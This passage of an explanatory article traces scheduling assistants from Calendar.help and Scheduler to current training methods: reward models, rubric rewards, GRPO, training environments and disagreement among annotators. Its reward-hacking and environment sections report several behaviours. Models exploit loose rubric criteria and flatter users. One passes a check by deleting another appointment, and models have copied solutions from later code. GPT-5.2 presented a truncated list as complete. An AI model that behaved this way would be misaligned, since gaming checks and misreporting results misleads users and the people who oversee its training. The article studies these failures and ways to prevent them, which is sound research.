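This is optimistic because it assumes that requests that no longer escalate become as quick as those that never did, and that the requests that still escalate are no harder on average than before. Neither is likely. Escalated requests took longer even in their microtasks, 3.4 minutes against 2.6, and a developer will naturally automate the easiest of them first. Suppose, for illustration, that the easier half of the escalated requests took 12 minutes each and the harder half 26.6, which keeps the average at 19.3. If the easier half now needs only its 3.4 minutes of microtasks, the new average across all requests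 is 10.2 minutes, or $2.54, so halving the number of macrotasks cuts the cost by a fifth.

The improvements that Cranshaw and colleagues describe remove the cases in which a skilled scheduler had the least to contribute, leaving those like the trip to Leeds. Schedulers had often written to invitees to ask for a phone number, so the researchers made that a standard step. They also planned a second automatic reminder, which they expected to bring in another 5% to 7% of replies, and automatic cancellation of the 14% of requests that nobody ever answered.

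### How answers became training data

As at x.ai, the workers' answers to live requests also served as training data. Suppose Cal offered Sam Tuesday at ten, Thursday at ten and Thursday at two, and Sam replied, "Either Thursday is fine." The worker would tick the two Thursday times, producing three training examples. Each would contain Sam's reply, one of the times and the correct answer, which is no for Tuesday and yes for both Thursday times.

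The researchers trained a simple statistical model on 80% of a sample of such replies and tested it on the rest. The model used a hand-made list of informative words, including the names of days, "first", "and", "all" and "none". It classified 87.8% of the individual times correctly, compared with 63.8% for a program that always gave the more common answer. But Cal needed the invitee's whole selection, and the model got every time on the ballot right in only 73.2% of replies, compared with 10.9% for the other program.

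Other steps were harder to automate. To find the requested meeting time, the researchers used SUTime, a Stanford program that picks out expressions such as "next Tuesday", and added a few rules, such as looking only at the latest email in a thread and preferring the expression closest to Cal's name. This method found the right duration in 62% of 994 requests and the right meeting time in 39%. Email threads are full of dates unrelated to the meeting. The researchers decided to show workers the program's guesses as suggestions. A worker could confirm the right one with a click, which would also supply another label for a better model.

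### How small errors add up

The drop from 87.8% to 73.2% is an example of a general problem. If a task has *n* steps, the software gets each one right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole task right is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*:

| Steps | 90% right per step | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
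| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |

If every ballot listed three times and errors were independent, 87.8% accuracy on each time would leave 68% of replies with no mistakes. The measured figure, 73.2%, is close to that, though ballots varied in length and errors are not independent. A confusing reply tends to cause several mistakes at once, so more of the other replies are free of mistakes than this calculation predicts.

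The same arithmetic applies to escalation. If a request has ten steps and each has a 91% chance of going through without a macrotask, 39% of requests will finish without one, which is also Calendar.help's figure. So a system can send most of its cases to an expert even if each step usually works. For 95% of ten-step requests to finish without a macrotask, each step would have to succeed 99.5% of the time.

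Some scheduling errors do little harm. If the model overlooks that Sam is free on Thursday at two, the coffee can still go ahead on Thursday at ten. But if it wrongly marks Tuesday as acceptable, the user may turn up for a meeting that Sam can't attend. The system sent low-confidence answers to people because an error that the software flags takes up only a few minutes of a worker's time, while one that it misses may cause the user much more trouble.

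### What Microsoft did next

Microsoft opened Calendar.help to the public through a waiting list in December 2016. Engadget's *Microsoft's Cortana bot can schedule meetings on your behalf* (2016) reported that, according to the company, the service used both machine and human intelligence. The project later became Scheduler, part of the Microsoft 365 office suite, and its assistant was named Cortana.

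By 2020 its software was much better at finding the relevant times in emails. Patra, Fufa and colleagues (2020), in *To Schedule or not to Schedule*, trained a model on an internal collection of about 49,000 emails with the relevant times marked. The model's F1 score for finding the times that mattered for the meeting was 0.94, compared with 0.68 for SUTime on the same emails. F1 combines the share of the times picked that are relevant with the share of relevant times that are picked, and its maximum is 1.

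On refusals, the system scored 0.90 when the sender ruled out a day with a word like "not" or "except". When the refusal was only implied, as in "I'm slammed on Thursday", it scored 0.54 and missed 60% of the days that people had ruled out. About one request in ten ruled out some time, and roughly half of the refusals that Patra and colleagues studied were implied. The software would therefore have missed a refusal in very roughly three requests out of a hundred, and could have proposed a day the sender had ruled out.

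*ScopeIt* (Suryanarayanan, Patra and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that removes irrelevant sentences from emails before other programs look for details. To train it, people labelled the relevant sentences in 12,737 messages. Accuracy rose from 72% to 96% at recognising a phone or conference call, and from 88% to 92% on the meeting's length. The system also recognised which emails it could ignore with 96% accuracy. If errors on these three tasks were independent, the system would get all three right 85% of the time, not counting errors on the place or date. A third of the time zones it extracted were still wrong.

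Human staff remained part of Scheduler. Valdez (2019) told customers in *Meet your Scheduler* that AI did not handle "ambiguous and complex tasks well" and that requests went to support staff when the software lacked confidence or the attendees were deadlocked. When the service launched in June 2021, Valdez (2021) wrote in *Scheduler, a new Microsoft 365 service, makes scheduling meetings easier and faster* that the software completed most requests automatically, but gave no percentage. Staff who stepped in could read the conversation from when Cortana joined, but could not open links or attachments.

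Scheduler cost $10 per user a month. At $3.20 a request, that would have paid for three meetings, so Microsoft must have expected either that requests would need much less human work than in 2016 or that many customers would rarely use the service. In September 2022, Microsoft announced, without giving a reason, that it would close Scheduler a year later. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Close Cortana Scheduler Service* (2022) suggests that too few customers may have had meetings complicated enough to justify the fee.

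Howie, the newer service that still sends uncertain cases to people, can afford little human time per meeting. GeekWire reported that in 2025 it had more than 1,000 paying customers and arranged more than 5,000 meetings a week, or roughly 22 a month for each customer. Its standard plan costs $25 a month, which is about $1.15 a meeting, enough to pay for less than five minutes of work at $15 an hour. If its difficult cases took as long as Calendar.help's, Howie could afford to escalate at most a quarter of its meetings, and that would leave nothing for computing or engineers. It could pay for more human work from its $95 plan, or by running at a loss for a while, as start-ups can.

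Clara Labs' *Pricing* now promises that "No human ever reads your emails" and offers 30 meetings for $80 a month. That is $2.67 a meeting, only 16 cents less than the cheapest rate when people did most of the work. Microsoft no longer pays a person to take part in the scheduling. Its *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026) says the current assistant can send emails and schedule meetings, but the user must approve each action first.

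## How is human judgement turned into training for current AI models?

When a Calendar.help worker ticked "Thursday", the researchers got the correct answer to a narrow question and could train a model on it directly. An assistant that writes its own replies is harder to train, because hundreds of replies to "Can you set up coffee with Sam next week?" would be acceptable. Developers therefore need a way to turn a person's opinion of a reply into a number that a training program can use.

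### Demonstrations

OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that followed instructions and led to ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork, after testing how well they spotted harmful answers and respected the preferences of different groups.

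Few people sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so the contractors had to write the first requests themselves. OpenAI trained an early model on this material and let customers try it, and the customers' requests then supplied most of the data. Contractors wrote demonstrations for many of the roughly 13,000 requests in the first dataset. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a program adjusts the model so that it is more likely to produce the demonstration, one word or part of a word at a time. If a demonstration starts with "Do you mean Sam Ortiz", the model learns to give "Ortiz" a higher probability after "Do you mean Sam".

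OpenAI asked the contractors to infer what the user wanted and to skip a request if it was very unclear. Skipping was a reasonable way to keep bad guesses out of the training data, but it left few examples of how to handle the most ambiguous requests. Ouyang and colleagues add that the contractors could misjudge the intention behind any customer's request, because they hadn't written it themselves.

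### From comparisons to a score

The contractors also ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. Ranking saves time because one ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, or 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. OpenAI trained a reward model, a language model altered to produce a number instead of text, on rankings for about 33,000 requests.

If *r*(A) is the reward model's score for answer A, the predicted chance that a trainer prefers A to B is:

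P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose answer A asks which Sam the user means and scores 1.5, while answer B books the first Sam in the address book and scores 0.5. The scores differ by 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that a trainer will choose A 73% of the time. A difference of 0 would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give 95%.

Training compares this prediction with the trainer's choice. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. It is 0.31 if the trainer chose A and 1.31 if the trainer chose B. The program then adjusts the reward model to reduce the error, which moves the two scores further apart in the first case and closer together in the second. Only differences between scores matter, so OpenAI could set the zero point anywhere, and chose the average score of the demonstrations.

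The reward model correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose judgements were not used to train it. This is close to the rate at which two contractors agreed with each other, about 73%.

The score can now train the assistant. The assistant answers a new request, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 further requests for this step, and no person had to read the answers. There is also a penalty for moving too far from the model that learned from demonstrations:

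reward = *r*(answer) − β × ln(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

Suppose an answer scores 2.0, the new model is 20 times as likely as the starting model to write it, and β is 0.1. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.3 and the reward is 1.7. Without a penalty, the assistant could drift towards odd answers unlike any that a contractor had judged, and the reward model might overrate them.

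Contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model, trained this way, to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should have used only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data liked InstructGPT's answers about as much as those who had.

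### Why preferences were a crude signal

A comparison doesn't record the trainer's reasons, so the reward model has to learn from the features that preferred answers share, and simple features are easier to learn than complicated ones. Suppose the better scheduling replies in a dataset usually confirm the time zone, which makes them a sentence longer. A reward model that scored replies only by length would predict most of the trainers' choices correctly. An assistant trained with that reward model could then score higher by writing longer replies that never mention a time zone.

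*Feeding the machine* gives a real example of the same problem, in which models learn to tell users that they have made an excellent point, which is much simpler than checking facts against reliable sources. Hiring experts to make the comparisons often produced answers that only sounded more expert. The penalty in OpenAI's formula limits the damage but doesn't remove its cause. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which training a model against one reward model eventually lowered its score from a better, "gold" reward model.

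Meanwhile, models were improving quickly at programming, thanks to automatic checks. According to *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature by Josh Dzieza in The Verge, the industry had begun to worry that progress in other areas was levelling off, and AI companies turned to rubrics. Developers still buy comparisons too. *Feeding the machine* quotes Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, as saying that the different kinds of data were "almost complementary to each other".

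### A rubric as a reward

As with the coffee rubric, the reward is points earned divided by points available. Suppose a user asks for an in-person meeting with two clients next week but forgets to say where. A trainer might write the five criteria below, shown with grades for three replies. All three replies propose a suitable time to the right people.

| Criterion | Points | Reply asks where | Reply ignores the place | Reply invents an address |
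|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right time zone | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Avoids a clash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Includes the right people | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Asks for the missing place | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Invents an address | −4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Reward | 17 available | 17/17 = 1.00 | 14/17 = 0.82 | 10/17 = 0.59 |

The negative criterion does not count towards the 17 points available. Without it, inventing an address would score 14/17, the same as ignoring the place, and training would not teach the assistant to avoid sending two clients to a building that doesn't exist.

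During training, an AI judge reads each reply and decides which criteria it meets, and a program adds up the weighted points. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark out of ten. This produced better assistants than the weighted sum, but makes it harder to see which criteria lowered a reply's mark.

Many developers and researchers use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to train assistants on these scores. The assistant answers the same request several times, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. Suppose one of four replies asks where to meet, one ignores the place and two invent an address, and the average score is 0.75. The reply that asks scores 0.25 above the average, so the algorithm makes replies like it more likely. The two with invented addresses score 0.16 below the average,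 so replies like them become less likely. If all four had invented an address, their scores would have been equal and the assistant would have learned nothing from them. Partial credit therefore helps, because it can give different scores to replies that would all fail a stricter test.

### Does it work on tasks without a checkable answer?

Gunjal and colleagues tested rubric training on medicine and science, with about 20,000 questions in each and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. For comparison, they trained the same model on overall marks from an AI judge that had no rubric. The best rubric method beat this by up to 31% on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. (Both are relative improvements.)

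The smaller improvement is more convincing because it was measured on multiple-choice questions, which have right answers that don't depend on how an AI judge rates the writing. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, and the researchers used the same AI judge for training and testing, so some of the improvement there may come from learning what that judge rewards.

They also varied who wrote the rubrics. The table gives scores on 1,000 HealthBench conversations that they had kept out of training.

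| What the model learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| An AI judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| Rubrics that an AI wrote unaided | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that an AI wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by people were no better than rubrics that an AI derived from a good answer, so an expert may be able to write only the answer and leave the rubric to an AI. But a generic rubric, with criteria such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question, which helps explain why developers order so many. *Feeding the machine* cites people in the data industry who said that one training run can use tens or hundreds of thousands of rubrics.

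Later results are similar, though some of the gains are small. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on 321 requests with expert-curated criteria, and the model's average score on 81 other requests, held back from training, rose from 0.756 to 0.795. This gain is a little overstated, because the researchers used the same 81 requests to pick the best of ten versions of the model. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes work that combined automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, and got better results than with either alone.

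How well a rubric works also depends on the question. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *QUBRIC* that open-ended questions lead to vague criteria. "How should I run my team's meetings?" might produce "gives useful advice", which almost any reply would satisfy. Narrowing the question can cause a different problem. If the new version asks for advice "in line with the March memo" and no such memo exists, every reply fails and the model learns nothing. Zhang and colleagues first had a stronger model list the key points of a good answer, then rewrote the question as a specific scenario around them.

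This is sensible for medical or scientific questions. But when an assistant has to cope with underspecified tasks, rewriting a request until it is easy to grade may remove the ambiguity the assistant was supposed to notice.

### How models exploit loose criteria

A reply that proposes no time at all gets the full 5 points for "Avoids a clash", because it clashes with nothing. Reinforcement learning is good at finding such loopholes because the assistant makes many attempts and the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the measured reward goes up but what it was meant to measure does not.

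Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much reward hacking happens. They trained a small model on medical and science questions, once with a weak AI judge and once with a strong one. Three of the best models then available rechecked the judges' decisions. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied but all three of these models rejected.

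With the weak judge, the rejected share by weight rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By late in training, then, most of the newly earned credit was false. With the strong judge the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The judges' mistakes were of three kinds, which are easy to imagine in scheduling:

- The judge accepts part of a criterion. The reply should give the time in London and in New York, but gives only London. This kind made up 36% of the mistakes.
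- It gives credit for something the reply never states. The reply should say that Sam has confirmed, and the judge infers it from "All set for Thursday!" These were 35%.
- It accepts something on the same topic. The reply should name the right time zone, but only remarks that time zones can be confusing. These were 29%.

The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes. A trainer can at least make the first kind of mistake less likely by splitting "gives the time in London and in New York" into two criteria.

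A better judge solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the three checking models pairs of medical answers, one from before and one from after training with the strong judge. The checkers preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by about 1 point but lowered conciseness by 2.9 and factual correctness by 0.85.

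The likely cause was the rubrics, which gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to being correct or leaving something out. A trainer who can list what a good answer includes still can't list everything that might be wrong with a bad one. The scheduling rubric has the same weakness, because it penalises an invented address but not an invented phone number, dress code or promise from Sam. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can satisfy even a safety criterion, such as advising the user to see a doctor, by adding the same disclaimer to every answer.

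Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once, and their evidence that the rubrics' imbalance caused the decline is correlational. AI models gave the final verdict, though they had agreed with human experts about as often as experts agree with each other.

Researchers have proposed several ways to stop models from exploiting rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of criteria at each training step, so a model can't reliably earn reward by following a fixed template. It can also hide similar criteria together, because any left visible would still reward the same trick. *RubricArmor* looks for faults in the rubric and repairs them before training starts.

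Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to tell when to stop training. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as long as the model is learning what the rubric asks for. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, at about the time the checking models' scores peaked. The training judge's scores kept rising after that.

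*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), however, argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. The two findings may be compatible if the kind of error matters. If a judge makes random mistakes, it will reward good and bad habits alike, and the mistakes should partly cancel out over thousands of attempts. But if it always accepts answers that meet only half of a compound criterion, the assistant learns to do only half the work.

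### Building a training environment

An assistant has to practise sending invitations and editing calendars, but it can't practise on real people. If it attempted each task 16 times, someone invited to coffee would receive 16 invitations. Real websites are also unsuitable, according to *CUA-Gym* (2026), because they require logins, limit the number of requests, and cannot be reset to the same starting point after each attempt.

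Vendors build copies of websites for training. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, reports that companies hire overseas developers to build them, and that OpenAI bought hundreds to develop its ChatGPT Agent. Brendan Foody, the chief executive of Mercor, said in a talk published as Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that an environment consists of apps, a "world" of files and messages to fill them, and tasks with some means of scoring the result.

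The same app can serve many tasks. In *CUA-Gym*'s mail program, the builders keep the code and change the messages, labels and unread counts. The inbox might contain Sam's "Thursday works" for one task and "I'm slammed on Thursday" for another.

*You Could Be Next* describes projects in which Mercor gives teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants email accounts, calendars and chat apps, and has them act out a piece of corporate business. In one example, a fictional mining company is considering a move into data centres. The team produces a hundred or more documents, including slide decks, meeting notes and financial forecasts, and another team uses them to write tasks.

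Software can do some of this work. *AgentMercury* (2026) generated 4,326 imaginary companies, most often with customer records, email and the chat program Slack, and drew ten tasks from each. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes AI agents making thousands of environments for a current model by writing files and filling databases in parallel. Quality is a bigger problem than quantity. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, quote one researcher complaining that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that people have an AI write it and barely check the result.

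Some faults belong in an environment because real offices have them. Surge AI's Corecraft simulates an online shop for computer parts, with over 2,500 records and 23 tools for searching and changing them. Some records are incomplete, some dates conflict, and searches return at most ten results, with no warning when there are more. When asked for every November order of a certain product, GPT-5.2 received exactly ten, the oldest from 18 November, and reported them as the full list.

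The builders then need a way to score each attempt. A program can check afterwards whether the right event is in the calendar, and an AI judge can grade the messages with a rubric. Checking only the final state encourages reward hacking. An assistant told to avoid clashes could pass by deleting Sam's other appointment. In programming tasks, models have looked up the solution in later versions of the same code. Barber and Denain's interviewees named robustness against such tricks as the most important quality of an environment, and one said that achieving it takes "many many iterations".

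Task difficulty also needs adjusting, because if a model always fails or always succeeds, GRPO has no differences in score between attempts to learn from. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3% at the start. At 3%, a group of 16 attempts has a 39% chance of containing at least one success, and a group of 64 has an 86% chance, which is presumably why others asked for one success in 64 or 128. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so the builders have another person try it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

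The best public evidence that this training carries over to other work comes from Surge. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 Corecraft tasks, with rubrics written by experts in the field. On 150 unseen tasks, the share in which the model met every criterion rose from 25% to 37%. It also improved on other groups' tests, from 69% to 76% on a customer-service test and from 19% to 26% on Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks in 32 programs. The number of Toolathlon tasks it completed in all three runs rose from 10 to 19, which suggests that it also became more dependable.

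Surge sells environments, so it benefits from this result, but familiarity with Corecraft does not easily explain the improvement on other groups' tests. Mehta and colleagues credit the realistic setting and the experts' rubrics, but they did not train a second model on a cheaper environment, so the study does not show whether those expensive parts were necessary.

Scheduling involves other people, but most current environments don't include any. Foody says most people he asks tell him that 60% or 70% of their job requires dealing with others, while he estimates that about 1% of AI tests measure this. These are rough guesses, but a simulated calendar is clearly much easier to build than a simulated person who changes his mind, forgets to reply and asks to bring a colleague.

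### One project from request to review

*You Could Be Next* describes Katya (a pseudonym), a former freelance journalist who joined a Mercor project that already had hundreds of workers. Managers called the customer only "the client". Each worker wrote a request that someone might send to a chatbot, then the ideal reply, then a detailed checklist of what made the reply ideal. A task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

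Suppose a project like hers was about scheduling. The trainer starts by writing the request, which often has to be a "stumper", one that the client's current model gets wrong. "Coffee with Sam next week" would probably be too easy by now. "Set up the usual with Sam and Priya before the board meeting" might work if "the usual" means an hour at Priya's office and the only evidence of that is an email from three months ago. Katya had to write stumpers on a later project. People who do this work find it difficult because models fail at unexpected tasks. A model can answer advanced physics questions and then recommend a change between train lines that don't connect.

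The trainer then writes the ideal reply, or "golden output". It might suggest meeting at Priya's office at two on Wednesday and mention the old email, so that the user can object if the arrangement has changed. Some projects also ask for a "reasoning trace", in which the trainer explains each step in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. Here the steps are to find the board meeting, search for earlier meetings of the three, and check who is free.

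The trainer then writes the rubric, and the golden output can be misleading. "Proposes Wednesday at two" describes the trainer's own reply, but Tuesday at four may be just as good. The criterion should be "proposes a time before the board meeting when all three are free". Foody similarly says that whoever writes the rubric for a slide deck has to think of ten good ways to make the deck and dozens of possible mistakes.

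Reviewers can test a rubric better by using it than by reading it. At Mercor, the model attempts a task ten times and each attempt is scored against the rubric. People and software then check whether the scores match the quality of the work. If the attempt that a careful person would rank first comes fourth, the rubric is faulty, and the reviewers can correct it before a training run rewards thousands of replies for the wrong thing.

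Mercor built its legal environment in similar stages but on a larger scale. Lawyers from large firms wrote a scenario based on a real project and outlined the emails and files that such a case would produce. AI models helped write the documents, which appeared in copies of Google's office programs. In one task, the model had to work out an oil-tanker company's maximum liability from the files. According to Foody, training on 1,800 tasks of this general kind raised an open model's score in corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6%.

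Foody says the tasks and rubrics need people more than any other part of the process. A model asked to write criteria for its own mistakes "might get half of them right and half wrong", which he considers too unreliable to train on. His company sells criteria written by people, but Gunjal and colleagues' results partly support him: the rubrics an AI wrote unaided were worse than those it based on a reference answer.

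## What happens when trainers disagree about the right answer?

Suppose two experienced trainers read the request "Can you set up coffee with Sam next week?" One wants the assistant to book Sam Ortiz, whom the user sees every month, and the other wants it to ask which Sam. If one misread the address book, the developer should correct that trainer's label. If both read it correctly and differ only in how much they would mind being asked, there may be no mistake to correct. The developer can't tell these cases apart from the data, which contain only the two conflicting labels.

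### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of items on which two trainers agree, but it flatters them, because people who answer at random also agree some of the time. Suppose two trainers mark 100 requests "act" or "ask", with these results:

| | Second trainer: act | Second trainer: ask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trainer: act | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| First trainer: ask | 10 | 20 | 30 |

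They agree on 80 requests, and each says "act" 70% of the time. If they had picked at random at those rates, both would say "act" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of requests and "ask" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would agree on 58% by chance. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If both trainers instead say "act" 90% of the time and still agree on 80 requests, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is −0.11. They agree on "act" 80 times and never on "ask", so the labels would be useless for teaching an assistant when to ask.

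Fleiss's kappa measures agreement among more than two trainers. Krippendorff's alpha does too, and it also works when some labels are missing. On a rating scale, a weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which is a kappa of about 0.46 if each answer in a pair was equally likely to be chosen.

### Mistakes and real differences

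In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several trainers had judged each pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four trainers each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2. Trainers preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference.

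The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and noted what caused each disagreement. A disagreement could have several causes, and the table shows the main ones.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one underspecified request, a user told the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer had the assistant introduce itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other showed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are fair readings, and even careful trainers could not tell which one the user meant.

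Underspecification therefore played a part in about 5% to 8% of all comparisons, including uncontested ones. The share is probably higher for scheduling, where requests leave out so much. The estimate is rough because the samples were small and causes are hard to assign. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 pairs from each collection, the kappas for their agreement with each other were 0.59 and 0.58.

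Errors in the answers played a part in at most a quarter of the contested pairs, so catching every error would still leave most of the disagreement. A developer can look for the cause of an individual disagreement by telling both trainers what the request left out. If both choose "act" once they learn that the user has only ever met one Sam, the request caused the disagreement. If they still disagree, they probably have different tastes, as the assistant's users will too.

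### How a split vote becomes a clear winner

Developers often take a majority vote before training a reward model, so a three-to-two vote for booking produces the same label as a five-to-nothing vote. Keeping every vote ought to help, because under the formula OpenAI used, a three-to-two split should train the reward model to predict a 60% preference, a score difference of only 0.4.

Training reward models on every vote instead of combined votes didn't help much in practice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained models both ways and tested them on 500 unseen pairs of answers from each collection. One HelpSteer2 model, trained on combined votes to predict scores on a five-point scale, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when the trainers agreed on a winner, and 1.34 points apart when some trainers strongly preferred each answer. Even the models trained on every vote did no better than chance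 when their score differences were used to tell contested pairs from settled ones. An assistant trained on such scores learns to satisfy the majority and gets almost no signal that a minority disagrees.

The researchers also trained models to predict both the average and the spread of trainers' opinions. Given one pair of answers that trainers disagreed about and one that they agreed about, these models identified the contested pair about 58% to 65% of the time, and remained about as good at predicting which answer people preferred. The gain is modest but useful, because an assistant could ask for clarification when it predicts disagreement.

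### Does rating single replies teach assistants to guess?

Many researchers suspect that preference comparisons discourage assistants from asking clarifying questions. The trainer sees one reply with a complete plan and another with only a question. The plan looks more helpful, and the trainer never sees how much better the next reply would be after the user answered.

Guidelines can also discourage clarifying questions. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later collection in the same series, tell trainers to penalise "too short answers missing important information". That is sensible for most requests, but a trainer who applied it literally would mark down a reply such as "Which Sam do you mean?"

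The suspicion is more popular than the evidence for it warrants. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, offer it only as speculation. The closest thing to a direct test is by Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They took real conversations between people, such as a volunteer supporting someone in distress, and had a model write the next message in the volunteer's place. They then counted requests for clarification, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". On average, models' messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain any of these.

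Shaikh and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing versions of the model Mistral before and after preference training. In the emotional-support conversations, follow-up questions fell from 20% of messages to 16%, but acknowledgements rose. Requests for clarification were below 1% both times, too rare for a useful comparison. They conclude that preference training erodes this kind of behaviour. Their figures support that for follow-up questions, but provide little evidence about clarifying questions like "Which Sam?"

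AI judges do seem to mark down clarifying questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had an AI judge score replies to underspecified requests out of ten. Replies that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5, and those that asked for clarification 6.9. A developer that used such a judge as a reward would teach its assistant not to ask, whatever human trainers prefer. Neither study measured how often human trainers reject a good question in favour of a confident guess, which is what the claim is about.

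*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working on a task together rarely asked about ambiguous wording and usually acted on an assumption. Language models sometimes asked for clarification where people had not.

### Judging a reply by what happens next

Researchers have tried to address this disagreement by judging a clarifying question on the conversation it leads to. Suppose five people send the coffee request. Three mean Sam Ortiz, and the other two each mean a different Sam. Booking Ortiz satisfies only three of them, while asking which Sam and then acting on the answer can satisfy all five, so asking is rated higher. If all five mean Ortiz, both replies satisfy everyone, and the method of Zhang, Knox and Choi favours booking without asking.

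They tested this on factual questions that people had typed into Google, using software to simulate the users. The F1 score below compares a system's answers with the set of answers that different users wanted. Its maximum is 100.

| Small model trained to | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Ask, by imitating examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Ask, then trained on ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
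| Ask, then trained on the outcome | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Training on outcomes beat training on single-reply ratings by 4 to 6 points. Every system in the last three rows always asks a question, so this comparison shows that single-reply ratings separate good questions from bad ones poorly, not that they favour guessing. Scores also rose on questions with only one accepted answer, from 25.4 to 38.3 for Llama 2. The simulated user had the target answer, so its replies may have contained hints that a real user could not give.

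When Llama 2 could either ask a clarifying question or answer, it asked about 56% of the time. Its choices matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% expected from random choices.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used longer tasks: editing documents, writing code and solving mathematics problems. For each possible reply, a simulated user continued the conversation for a few turns, and the researchers scored the result:

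reward = success at the task − penalty for length + an AI judge's score for engagement

In one example, a user wanted a program to split a text file into words. One reply gave a full program that made several wrong assumptions, and another asked the user about those points. A judge that saw only the immediate reply preferred the program, but the reply that asked scored higher when the reward was based on later turns.

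The trained model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, solved 16.5% of the mathematics problems. The same base model with an instruction to ask questions solved 12.5%. Real people noticed the difference as well. Wu and colleagues paid 201 people to write a document with one of three assistants, and those with the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those with the original and finished in 10.4% less time. The model with the instruction took longest, because it kept asking unnecessary questions. (One user of the trained model also complained of having to repeat information.)

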